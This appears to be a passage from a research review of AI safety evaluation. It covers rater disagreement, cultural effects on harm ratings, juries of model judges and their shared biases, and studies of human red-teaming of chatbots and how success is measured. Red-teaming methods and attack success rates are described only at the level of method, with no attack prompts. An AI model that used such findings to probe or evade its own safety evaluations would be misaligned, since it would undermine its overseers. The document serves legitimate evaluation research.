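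A single set of ratings can call for all of these treatments. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used simple models to infer the rules that individual raters followed when they judged 350 conversations. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better training could remove this mistake. Others marked replies as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions didn't specify whether that was enough. Oesterling and colleagues recommend clearer instructions for cases like this and deliberation where people hold different values, whereas a majority vote treats all of these cases the same way.

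It makes sense to look first for mistakes and unclear instructions, then for facts that could settle the dispute. Any disagreement that remains is a better candidate for a fair procedure. The boundaries between these cases are blurry, though. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying an instruction often means choosing between values. A developer who writes "changing the subject is acceptable" makes the instruction clearer but also takes a side.

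### Can the median of five models cancel their biases?

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses five models to judge harm in medical answers. Ministral-14B answered 3,000 exam and research questions. Ministral and four other models then scored the 2,849 answers that weren't blank for seven kinds of harm, from misinformation to loss of privacy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system flags an answer as "Critical" if the median of the five scores for any kind of harm reaches 0.4. It flagged 13.4% of answers to one set of clinical questions.

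Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa list "bias cancellation" among the advantages of this jury. They are right that the median limits the influence of one eccentric judge. If four judges score an answer 0.1 and the fifth scores it 0.6, the median is 0.1, while the mean would be 0.2. This is useful for their jury because the Gemma model's scores for social harm were about twice the jury's average.

Two unreliable judges who err in the same direction can change the verdict of a panel of five, even if the other three are reliable. Suppose the reliable judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, with a median of 0.2. If both unreliable judges give 1.0, the median of all five becomes 0.5 and the system flags the answer. The claim that two unreliable judges can't corrupt the verdict therefore goes too far, because it assumes that the panel's median will equal that of the reliable three. The panel's median only has to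 stay between the lowest and highest reliable scores. And if all five judges score everything 0.2 too low, the median will also be 0.2 too low.

The averaging formula describes means, but any error that all the judges share passes into the median too. For five judges with s² = 1 and no shared bias, the squared error of the average would be 0.2 if their errors were uncorrelated and 0.6 if the correlation were 0.5. Deciding which figure is closer requires knowing the correlation between the judges' errors.

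Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa report correlations of 0.23 to 0.53 between the scores of pairs of judges. Scores can rise and fall together because the judges all recognise the same bad answers, or because they all misjudge the same good ones. Telling these apart requires correct answers from another source, such as physicians' labels, which the study lacks, as its authors acknowledge.

One of Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's own examples may show a shared error. A question describes a 14-year-old girl who has returned from Indonesia with fever, diarrhoea, an enlarged liver and spleen, and a rash. Ministral answered that the likely cause was the typhoid bacterium. Four judges scored this answer between 0.5 and 0.7 for informational harm, so the system flagged it. But these are textbook symptoms of typhoid, and Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say the verdict may be a false alarm. Only Ministral scored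 the answer below the threshold. It may have been lenient because it had written the answer, but the median may have removed the one sound judgement. A single case can't show how often this happens.

The instructions could also push every judge in the same direction. They define scores from 0.2 to 0.5 as "Acceptable", with only minor concerns, but the system flags any median of 0.4 or more. Three judges who each report a minor concern can therefore produce a "Critical" verdict, and adding more judges with the same instructions wouldn't correct this.

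To support the claim about bias, the study would need physicians to assess a sample of the answers without seeing the jury's scores. The sample should include answers that the jury passed, since otherwise the physicians would miss any harms that all five judges missed. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 16 flagged answers, so it would be sensible to include extra flagged ones and adjust for that in the analysis. Kohli's estimates stabilized at around 200 items, which suggests a first check needn't be very large.

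Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa could use those assessments to calculate each judge's average error, which would show whether the biases point in different directions. They could also calculate the correlation between errors for every pair of judges, and they should count how often three or more judges are wrong together. For example, if each judge wrongly flagged 20% of harmless answers and their errors were independent, at least three would wrongly flag the same harmless answer about 6% of the time. A rate close to 20% would mean that the jury was little better than one judge. They should report the results separately for each kind of harm, because judges that make different mistakes about drug doses may still make the same mistakes about privacy.

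Physicians could settle many disputes about factual errors this way. They would help less with "autonomy", one of the seven harms, which includes paternalism. Two doctors may agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether an answer pushes a patient too hard towards one treatment, and patients may disagree with both of them.

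## How raters' backgrounds change safety ratings

A panel of people from different backgrounds makes fewer shared mistakes only if background affects how people rate. Developers can easily record a rater's age, gender and country, but if those facts predict little about how the person rates, a developer could recruit a panel that looks diverse and still get much the same ratings as before.

### Culture and demographics in eight datasets

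In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that only eight of 1,062 candidate safety datasets recorded both raters' demographic details and the countries they come from. Raters in these eight datasets judged online comments, chatbot conversations, generated images or types of harmful content for qualities such as offensiveness, toxicity and stereotyping.

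The datasets don't record which culture raters identify with, so Saakyan and colleagues inferred it from their countries, using a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map draws on the World Values Survey and places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Countries with similar values and histories form cultural zones. These zones don't follow geography exactly. For example, the "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines.

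The next step was to separate the reasons why ratings vary. In its simplest form, the statistical model is

rating = overall average + rater effect + item effect + remaining error.

The rater effect is how strict a person is across all items, and the item effect is how harmful people in general find an item. Saakyan and colleagues then added demographic variables or cultural zones and measured how much of the variation between raters these explained. Age, gender and (where available) ethnicity reduced this variation by 5.25% on average, and cultural zones reduced it by 5.08%. Adding cultural zones to a model that already included demographics also improved predictions in six of the eight datasets.

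The average for culture depends heavily on the CulturalFrames dataset, where zones reduced the variation by 18.43%. Without it, the average falls to about 3.2%. In CulturalFrames, people from each culture judged a different set of images, so higher ratings could come from stricter raters or from more stereotyped images. PRISM, another of the six datasets, has a similar problem because each person rated their own chatbot conversation.

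The main finding holds without these two datasets. In the other four where culture had an effect beyond that of demographics, people from different countries rated the same items. One of the four, D3, doesn't record ethnicity, so some of the apparent effect of culture there may be due to ethnicity.

### A clear effect that explains little

Raters' cultural zone clearly affects their ratings but explains only about 5% of the variation between raters. In the D3 dataset, people in 21 countries rated comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The analysis used 139,184 ratings by 4,075 people. Those in the African-Islamic zone gave ratings 0.30 points higher on average than those in the English-speaking zone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.36). With so many raters, the estimate is precise, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

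Individuals within a zone differ by much more than this. The rater effects in D3 have a standard deviation of about 0.66 points. If you picked one rater at random from each of these two zones, the one from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter only about 63% of the time.

The share is also smaller when measured against all sources of variation. In D3, the variance between raters is 0.43, and the total, including differences between comments and the remaining error, is 1.97. Accounting for cultural zones reduces the variance between raters by 5.22%, or about 0.022, which is about 1% of the total.

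A small effect can still matter when a whole panel comes from one zone, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose a developer wants the average judgement of people across all of D3's zones but recruits from only one. With ten raters per comment, the difference between zones would typically account for about 13% of the expected squared error, and individual differences between raters for most of the rest. With 100 raters, the individual differences would largely cancel out, and the zone difference would account for about 60% of the error that remained.

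### When one quadrant objects

Groups whose ratings differ little on average can still differ a lot on particular items. To find these items, Saakyan and colleagues used the map's two axes to divide countries into four quadrants. They call an item "culturally sensitive" if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably rate it unsafe while majorities in the others would probably rate it safe. A quadrant needs at least three raters to count.

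For example, one D3 comment begins "Disgusting!" and asks how long the Roman Catholic Church will take "to wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries rated it as harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did.

The method has to judge from these few ratings what most people in each quadrant would think. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of objection from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If k of n raters object, the updated distribution for the true rate is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the probability that a majority would object is the part of that distribution above 0.5. For the two groups this gives

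- secular, self-expression (0 of 8): (1/2)⁹ ≈ 0.002
- traditional, self-expression (5 of 5): 1 − (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.984.

The score is the probability that the majority in one quadrant objects, multiplied by the probability that the majority in each other quadrant doesn't. For these two quadrants, the score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98.

Only 0.07% of the D3 comments, or about three of them, score above 0.95. Saakyan and colleagues count an item as sensitive if it scores above 0.5, which 10.9% of D3 comments do. Across the six datasets that allow the calculation, the average is 10.5%, and it falls to 3.4% if the threshold is 0.7.

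A comment can score 0.5 with little disagreement. If two quadrants supply ten raters each, a comment passes when six people object in one quadrant and four in the other, which can easily happen by chance. The table shows how often a comment would pass if culture made no difference and the same share of people in both quadrants objected to it.

| People who object in each quadrant | Passes 0.5 by chance | Passes 0.7 by chance |
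|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 30% | 8% | 4% |
| 40% | 21% | 9% |
| 50% | 28% | 10% |

The problem is mainly with borderline comments, and a third quadrant would reduce it from 21% to about 13%. But borderline comments are also where one would look for cultural disagreement. Saakyan and colleagues report how the rate changes with the threshold, but don't estimate how many items would pass by chance. They could do so by shuffling the quadrant labels among the raters many times and counting the items that pass each time. If 6% of the D3 comments passed with shuffled labels, for example, only about five of the 10.9 percentage points would need a cultural explanation.

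The method's own scores are another reason for caution. The 485 flagged D3 comments have an average score of about two-thirds, judging by how many pass each higher threshold. So even if the method's assumptions are correct, about a third of these comments aren't ones that only that quadrant's majority would object to. The true share is probably higher, because the method treats the quadrants' views as independent, while a comment that offends people in one quadrant is more likely to offend people in others.

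### Are these missed harms?

Saakyan and colleagues describe the flagged items as unsafe content that a less diverse panel would label safe, and put the share missed at roughly 10%. The 485 comments are the total for four panels, each leaving out one quadrant, so no single gap in recruitment would have this effect. A panel without raters from traditional, survival countries would miss 289 of them, or 6.5% of the usable comments in D3, and one without raters from secular, survival countries would miss 12, or 0.3%.

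A developer that recruited raters from only one quadrant could do worse than 10%. It would miss comments that raters in just one of the other three quadrants objected to. It would also miss comments that raters in two or three of those quadrants objected to, which the method doesn't count. Many developers may be closer to this position than to having a panel that lacks only one quadrant.

It's also doubtful whether everything on the list is a harm. In most of the datasets with graded scales, any rating above "completely safe" counts as unsafe, so rating a comment faintly offensive has the same effect as rating it vile. Saakyan and colleagues had to raise this cut-off for a dataset about the severity of harmful topics, because otherwise every item would have counted as unsafe.

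The harder difficulty is moral. Another of their examples is a post that congratulates Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality & the grooming". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries called it harmful, but only one of five from secular, survival countries did. Most people who accept that hate speech is a harm would say the 11 had noticed a real harm. The five people who objected to the comment about the Catholic Church may have recognised contempt for believers, or may only have disliked its criticism of a powerful institution. Both items count as missed harms, but the ratings can't settle whether both should.

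Under this rule, any one quadrant can make an item unsafe, and the others can't overrule it. Saakyan and colleagues warn that developers who always side with the group that objects may end up with models that refuse too much or censor. In the chatbot case, the rule would count mockery of a doctrine as demeaning as soon as one quadrant's majority thought so. The developer would then have settled the most disputed part of its definition without discussing it. It would be better to treat a flagged item as a reason to ask people why they objected.

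### Individual habits and the text itself

Even within one country, people disagree a lot about harm. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 chatbot prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. They also collected demographic details and measured the raters' values, moral views and empathy.

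Features of the prompts, such as a connection with crime or harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion didn't predict ratings on their own.

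Li and colleagues point out that raters' traits could never have explained much of the total variation, because most of it comes from the prompts. This is fair, since choosing prompts that range from harmless to horrifying makes content look important. The 2.3% is also a share of all the variation, so it should be compared with the 1% that cultural zones explain in D3, not the 5%.

People's own ratings helped GPT-4.1 predict how they would rate other prompts. Li and colleagues gave the model example ratings for 100 of the prompts and had it predict individuals' ratings of the other 50. With no examples, its predictions were off by 26.3 points on average. The group's average ratings reduced the error only to 25.4 points, while the individual's own ratings reduced it to 19.6. A summary of the person's values, which GPT-4.1 had written from those same ratings, gave an error of 23.3. The experiment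 shows that people have stable rating habits that a group average doesn't capture, but not how much a demographic profile would have captured, because Li and colleagues didn't test one in the same way.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) compared the effects of raters and texts on a larger scale, using four English datasets of harmful language with up to 19 rater characteristics and more than 300 text features. The statistical method shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero, leaving only well-supported ones. In the datasets on offensiveness and hate speech, no rater characteristic had a well-supported effect by itself. Most of the well-supported effects came from text features, such as the number of hateful or negative words.

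Some interactions between factors also remained. In the offensiveness data, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech data, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals tended to give higher ratings than younger liberals. Someone who compared only age groups could miss this because the two differences can offset each other.

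An earlier study of the same offensiveness data found that raters' characteristics affected their ratings. Maurer and colleagues think these effects may have disappeared in their own analysis because they gave each rater a personal baseline. Only 262 people supplied the roughly 13,000 ratings, about 50 each. If a few strict raters happen to be old, their hundreds of ratings can make older people look strict in general, unless the analysis accounts for who produced each rating. Many safety datasets also contain many ratings from each person, so claims about groups are suspect when the analyst has treated every rating as independent evidence.

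Maurer and colleagues also randomly split D3's raters into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. The only personal characteristic whose effect passed their statistical test by itself in both halves was "care", a questionnaire measure of how strongly someone believes in protecting vulnerable people from harm. About half of all the effects that passed did so in both halves. Two panels with similar backgrounds can therefore partly disagree about who objects to what. These results are compatible with the differences between cultural zones in the same dataset, because Maurer and colleagues used a stricter test and compared country with moral values as competing explanations.

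In the last dataset, on toxic comments, the characteristics that remained in every sample were whether a rater was fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought a site should remove it. These nearly restate the rating, and they don't explain why the rater found the comment toxic.

Demographic groups predict so little about ratings partly because their members disagree about morality. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) reports no statistically significant link between raters' demographic traits and their moral foundations, which are the broad concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority, that guide their moral judgements. *Just a strange pic* (2025) examines raters' comments on generated images. The moral reasoning in these comments helped predict how harmful people found an image and where they disagreed. Some raters also confused safety with image quality, which recruiting different people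 wouldn't necessarily fix.

For each of many everyday dilemmas in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people chose the better of two actions. All demographic groups preferred the action that displayed a given trait about equally often. This is a useful counterexample, although similar averages could hide opposite preferences on particular dilemmas.

### Where group membership does help

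Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) got better results from demographics in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They built a system that uses a rater's demographic details to choose which of several specialised sub-models predicts the rating. On a dataset of toxic comments with more than 17,000 raters, the system outperformed every other system tested for every demographic group. It did less well on 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, where the researchers found that demographics had little influence.

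Even there, groups may differ on particular points. Oesterling and colleagues, who inferred raters' unstated rules from the same 350 conversations, also looked for rules that differed between groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters also objected to a reply that seemed to give medical advice by suggesting tea for a cough, while raters with less education did not. These differences are plausible, but Oesterling and colleagues found and checked the rules on the same conversations, so they would need a new set to show that the differences weren't due to chance.

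To stop a majority vote from erasing such views, they suggest adding underrepresented groups' rules to the majority's. Their models can only learn reasons to call a reply unsafe, so each added rule would make the combined standard stricter. The same limitation makes the count of culturally sensitive items hard to interpret.

Age and gender quotas are a weak way for a developer to find raters who disagree in useful ways. The developer could instead give every rater the same borderline replies and use the results to find people with different rating habits. It could also ask raters about their moral views. Saakyan and colleagues accept that individual values predict ratings better than demographics do, but say that values are costly and hard to collect on a large scale. That is a fair reason to use country as a substitute in a worldwide project, but a weaker one for a panel of 20. Quotas also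 don't guarantee that raters will know a specific taunt. Studies that match raters to the group under attack test that knowledge more directly.

### Model judges as substitutes

A model judge learns its standards from people, even though it has no age or nationality itself. A developer might hope to apply many standards with one model by having it imitate people from each part of the world in turn.

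Saakyan and colleagues tested this with four models. They trained two small open ones, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on part of the human ratings, and gave GPT-5 Nano and Gemini-3 Flash written descriptions of the cultural quadrants. Each model had to predict whether a majority in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. They compared the models with a rule that always predicts "unsafe". The models beat this rule on two datasets but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three with ratings from all four quadrants. For two of D3's quadrants, no model beat it.

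This failure should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. All four models were small or built for speed, and stronger ones might do better. The correct answers were also uncertain, because a quadrant's verdict could come from as few as three people, so even a perfect imitator would get some wrong. Xu and colleagues found that a language model's ratings matched human ones moderately well when they asked it to answer as people with particular demographic profiles. But a developer that wants to replace raters needs evidence that imitation works for the groups it is leaving out, which Saakyan and colleagues' results don't provide.

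Models may be more useful for deciding which items people should rate. In another test, Saakyan and colleagues trained the two open models to tell culturally sensitive D3 comments from those that every quadrant considered safe. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of sensitive comments a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Gemma scored 0.72, while flagging every comment would have scored 0.67 because half the test comments were sensitive.

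The gain sounds tiny but could still save work. A model would get an F1 of 0.72 if it caught 75% of the sensitive comments and wrongly flagged a third of the safe ones. Suppose a developer used it on 1,000 comments, 110 of them sensitive. It would flag about 380, including about 82 of the sensitive ones, so human raters could find three-quarters of the disagreements by reading under 40% of the comments. However, models trained on D3 failed at this task on the other two datasets, so a developer would have to collect ratings from a diverse panel on its own material before a model could help reduce the number of ratings needed. Some of the comments the model learned from were also probably flagged by chance.

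Safety ratings also depend on which model acts as the judge. Oesterling and colleagues had five models from the GPT-4o and Qwen families label chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the replies, even when both came from the same family. A developer could therefore change its chatbot's reported safety rate just by switching judges. These are older models, and the dataset came without detailed guidelines, so newer judges with clear instructions might conflict less.

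Model scores also seem to follow human opinion less closely where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models (which developers use to score replies during training) and four model judges. The correlations were substantially lower for the replies that raters disagreed about most.

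The study is about the quality of replies, and safety ratings might behave differently. Some of the drop would occur even with a perfect judge. When 25 people disagree strongly on a five-point scale, their average is less precise and usually falls near the middle, so there is less variation for any judge to track. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4 and the true averages had a standard deviation of 0.3, even a judge that gave every true average exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the measured averages.

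Even with better predictions of the average rating, a safety team wouldn't know how much raters disagree about a reply. An average of 3 could mean that everyone finds the reply mildly offensive, or that half the raters see nothing wrong with it and the other half find it vile. Jiang and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they had kept all 25 ratings. A developer that stores only a model judge's score can't tell which replies to show to people who might object.

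## What diverse red teams find

Unlike raters, who judge material that someone else has chosen, red teamers produce their own, so their backgrounds could affect an evaluation through both what they try and what they notice in the replies. People who say that diverse red teams are better may mean that these teams provoke more failures, cover more kinds of failure, or recognise failures that others overlook, and a team can do one of these without the others.

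Suppose the chatbot has two faults. It sometimes insults the religious minority, and it adds extremism warnings to innocent questions about fasting. On a uniform team of four, each tester has a 50% chance of provoking an insult and a 5% chance of finding the warnings. On a mixed team, two testers have the same chances, while two members of the religion have a 10% chance with the insults and a 40% chance with the warnings. If the testers work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a given fault is

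1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄),

where each p is one tester's chance of finding it.

| Team | Expected successes | Finds the insults | Finds the warnings | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.2 | 94% | 19% | 17% |
| Mixed | 2.1 | 80% | 68% | 54% |

The uniform team would have a slightly higher attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. But the mixed team is about three times as likely to find both faults. Red-teaming results are usually reported as attack success rates. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found the measure in 66 of 76 red-teaming papers.

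Real testers face a similar trade-off. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* describes two experiments in which some people earned bonuses for the harm they elicited and others for harm weighted by its novelty. Those paid for novelty searched new areas but found it harder to elicit harassment. Their prompts were more varied but the model's replies weren't consistently more varied, so getting people to try different things doesn't guarantee they will find different faults.

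### An experiment from 2024

*STAR* (2024), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closest to testing diversity directly. The researchers collected their data in January 2024, so the model they tested is now out of date. They recruited 225 red teamers and 286 raters, all in the United States, and many people did both jobs. The red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. For each conversation, a program wrote instructions that named a rule for the chatbot to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

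The researchers planned for members of the targeted group to carry out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half. Members got the chatbot to break the rule they were aiming at in 26% of cases, and outsiders in 29%. On a second measure, which apparently counted any broken rule, members succeeded in 41% of cases and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These results leave open whether background makes a difference to attackers. Judging from the reported p-values, the data are compatible with anything from a nine-point disadvantage to a three-point advantage for members on the targeted rule, and from a one-point disadvantage to a 13-point advantage on any rule. Harding's theory predicts the largest gain when affected people help choose the questions, but the instructions told everyone which rule and which group to attack, so they could choose only the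 topic of conversation.

Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from *STAR*, two earlier red-teaming exercises and real use into 20 clusters by subject. About a quarter of the *STAR* conversations were in a cluster about gender and race bias, and racism was the next most common subject. Clear instructions had evidently directed the team's attention to these subjects. But no uniform team received the same instructions, so the comparison can't show whether diversity led the team to cover more subjects.

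All three exercises differed sharply from the real conversations, which users had flagged because the chatbot behaved badly. The largest cluster of flagged conversations, 954 out of 3,165, was about advice and recommendations. Only about 1% of the *STAR* conversations belonged to that cluster, and even fewer from the earlier exercises. Users may have flagged advice for being useless rather than harmful, and the clusters may partly reflect differences in writing style. Even so, a developer that wants to know what troubles its users could learn more from their complaints than from another red team.

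A red team that is diverse in some characteristics can also have large gaps in others. The researchers sought an even spread of race and gender, but of the 313 participants, only about four (1.3%) said they were Muslim and five (1.6%) said they were Jewish. A developer worried about insults to a religious minority would have to recruit members of that minority specifically.

### Does stricter mean more accurate?

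*STAR* found clearer differences in how people judged the conversations. Raters who belonged to the targeted group said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The overall figures are less clear, so the difference for hate speech is safer to rely on. Members judged a rule broken in 45% of cases according to both the paper's text and its table, but the rate for outsiders is 30% in the text and 39% in the table. The 30% looks like a mistake, because outsiders' rates for hate speech and stereotypes were both 41%, and combining them can't give 30%. Even 39% is slightly too low, unless the researchers combined the ratings in some unusual way.

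Members of the targeted group and outsiders also mostly rated different conversations. Only members rated 59% of the conversations, only outsiders rated 24%, and both rated 17%, so some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations. Comparing the two groups on the shared 17% alone would remove this problem but leave fewer ratings.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that matching raters to the targeted group makes ratings more sensitive. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, so calculating it requires knowing which cases are real. *STAR* shows only that members of the targeted group said "broken" more often than outsiders did. The extra cases could be real violations that outsiders missed, false alarms or a mixture.

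The raters' written reasons suggest that members and outsiders noticed different things. Members were more likely to object when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders were more likely to accept a reply because it contained a disclaimer, but they also seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's bigoted remark. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that members simply object more readily to everything.

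A developer could test the two explanations by adding harmless conversations that mention the group. If members flagged those more often too, a lower threshold would explain at least part of the gap. If they flagged only the coded insults more often, better knowledge would be more likely to explain it. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that affected communities should have priority in judging offence against them, which is a claim about legitimacy rather than accuracy.

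Matching raters to groups makes it harder to compare how the chatbot treats different groups. The researchers report that the chatbot was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. In most cases, though, raters belonged to the group the conversation was about, so the chatbot may have treated the groups differently, or the raters may have applied different standards. Having everyone rate a shared set of conversations would help separate these explanations.

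### Asking a third person

Two people rated each *STAR* conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by two or more points, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a third rating with reasons. The arbitrator had to meet the same requirements of expertise or group membership as the raters. The researchers kept all three ratings, so a later reader could see who had objected and why.

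Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the answers to "broken" and "not broken". Weidinger and colleagues call this reasonable and comparable to earlier red-teaming work, but it's well below the usual target of 0.8. The raters' written reasons help explain the low agreement. Raters disagreed about whether a story promoted or condemned discrimination, and about whether to blame the chatbot when a user had tricked it. Clearer instructions could settle some of these cases, but the researchers couldn't have identified them from alpha alone.

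It remains unclear whether arbitration produces better verdicts. Many arbitrators weighed both sides carefully, but a verdict can be wrong even when its explanation is thoughtful. Giving the same disputes to a second set of arbitrators would at least have shown whether the verdicts were repeatable. Arbitration also happens only when raters disagree, so if neither rater recognises the "simple people" taunt, the conversation will never reach an arbitrator who might.

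### Testers who are the target

A more recent paper, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), examines what people bring when they test for prejudice against themselves. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, and employers, relatives and prospective partners often look down on their graduates. In the study, 20 students and graduates of these universities tested chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for this stereotype, most of them for 45 minutes. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call.

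Participants drew on their own experience. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, so he tested what the chatbot would write about a tutor like him. Others felt a familiar unease at a reply and asked further questions. Participants also objected to replies that contained no insult. The fault they recorded most often was an unstated assumption that regional universities or their graduates were inferior. Some replies, for example, treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts.

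The work also hurt the participants. Their distress and negative emotions rose sharply between the start and end of the task, and they became more conscious of stigma. Their regard for their group fell, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.049, with several outcomes tested). Their self-esteem as individuals didn't change significantly. One participant said the chatbot's replies felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me". Five people reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

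Most participants nevertheless valued the experience. Fourteen of the 20 said the session was too short, and many said they were proud to use painful experiences to protect other people. But they had volunteered knowing they would see offensive material, and the researchers had excluded applicants who showed certain signs of trauma. A developer that assigned the same work to employees from the group might see more harm and less enthusiasm.

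Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this depended on being the target. Graduates of Seoul universities, given the same training and time, might have found the same faults, fewer or different ones. They might also have become distressed. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that playing a malicious user can itself harm a tester's mental health. One pattern in the Korean study also seems to conflict with *STAR*. The Korean participants often objected when a chatbot failed to challenge prejudice, an objection more typical of outsiders in *STAR*. Differences in the countries, the stereotypes or the instructions might explain this.

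The participants also judged their own success, so their results reflect both how well they provoked failures and how readily they recognised them. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successful attempts (correlation 0.49). They may have been better attackers, or they may have counted replies that others would not have. Independent raters who didn't know who had written each prompt could have distinguished between these explanations.

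Kim and colleagues treat *STAR* as evidence that people gain expertise from lived experience, but its ratings alone can't establish that. The Korean study supports the idea better because its participants could explain what was wrong with a reply and where they had encountered the same attitude before.

### The missing comparison

No newer controlled experiment seems to have compared a mixed red team with a uniform one of the same size, with the same time and instructions. Kim and colleagues still leave comparing in-group and out-group testers to future work. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, likewise includes who should participate among the questions red teaming raises.

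Without such an experiment, the best case for diversity is language. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes an exercise that the Singapore government agency ran in late 2024 to find cultural bias in four models. The participants, who worked in English and regional languages, included more than 300 people online and 54 specialists in language, society and culture from nine countries. According to Campaign Asia, 86.1% of the incidents of bias they found took only one prompt. Most of these incidents therefore required little skill at attacking chatbots, though knowing the language and the local stereotypes probably helped a great deal. However, short exercises tend to find the easy faults first.

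The participants also found that the most important stereotypes varied by place. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that race may matter most in Singapore, and religion or geography elsewhere. A team that speaks only English can't judge a reply in Thai, so a team that speaks more languages will almost certainly cover more of a multilingual system. It is much less clear that a team of English speakers from different backgrounds will cover more than a team from similar backgrounds.

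Some researchers simulate diverse testers instead of recruiting them. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaTeaming*, had an automated tester write prompts from the viewpoint of invented experts and ordinary users. This raised the attack success rate by up to 144.1% compared with an existing automated method, while keeping the prompts diverse. A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), studied 11 people using such a tool. Success tended to be lower among those who wrote more personas and higher among those who spent more effort editing the prompts. In a group this small, one or two unusual participants could produce much of that pattern. Neither result shows that an automated tester writing as a member of a religion would know a taunt that real members know.

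### Whoever writes the instructions

A varied team may still search narrowly if everyone follows the same narrow instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and the rest automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others defined one risk in detail. Two teams could test the same system for the same harm with almost entirely different instructions.

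The researchers ran a simulation to see how much this matters. They took instructions from five real exercises for human testers, including the Korean study, and had a language model rewrite them for three types of harm at three levels of detail. The same model, set up differently, then followed each of the 45 versions to attack five target models. This produced 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. A different model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

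The effect of specificity depended on the type of harm, as these success rates show.

| Harm named in the instructions | General type | Narrower type | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Averaged over all three types, general instructions did best (18.3%), followed by the most specific (17.3%) and those in between (16.1%). General instructions were not the best for psychological harm, though, so the averages alone might mislead a developer.

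Success rates were 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones. Instructions with examples of what to look for did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while those that defined harm did worse than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). These three results are weaker evidence than the results on specificity, because the researchers didn't vary length, examples or definitions independently. Whether a version contained examples or a definition depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from. So although there were thousands of attempts, they compare only a few documents, which differ in many other ways.

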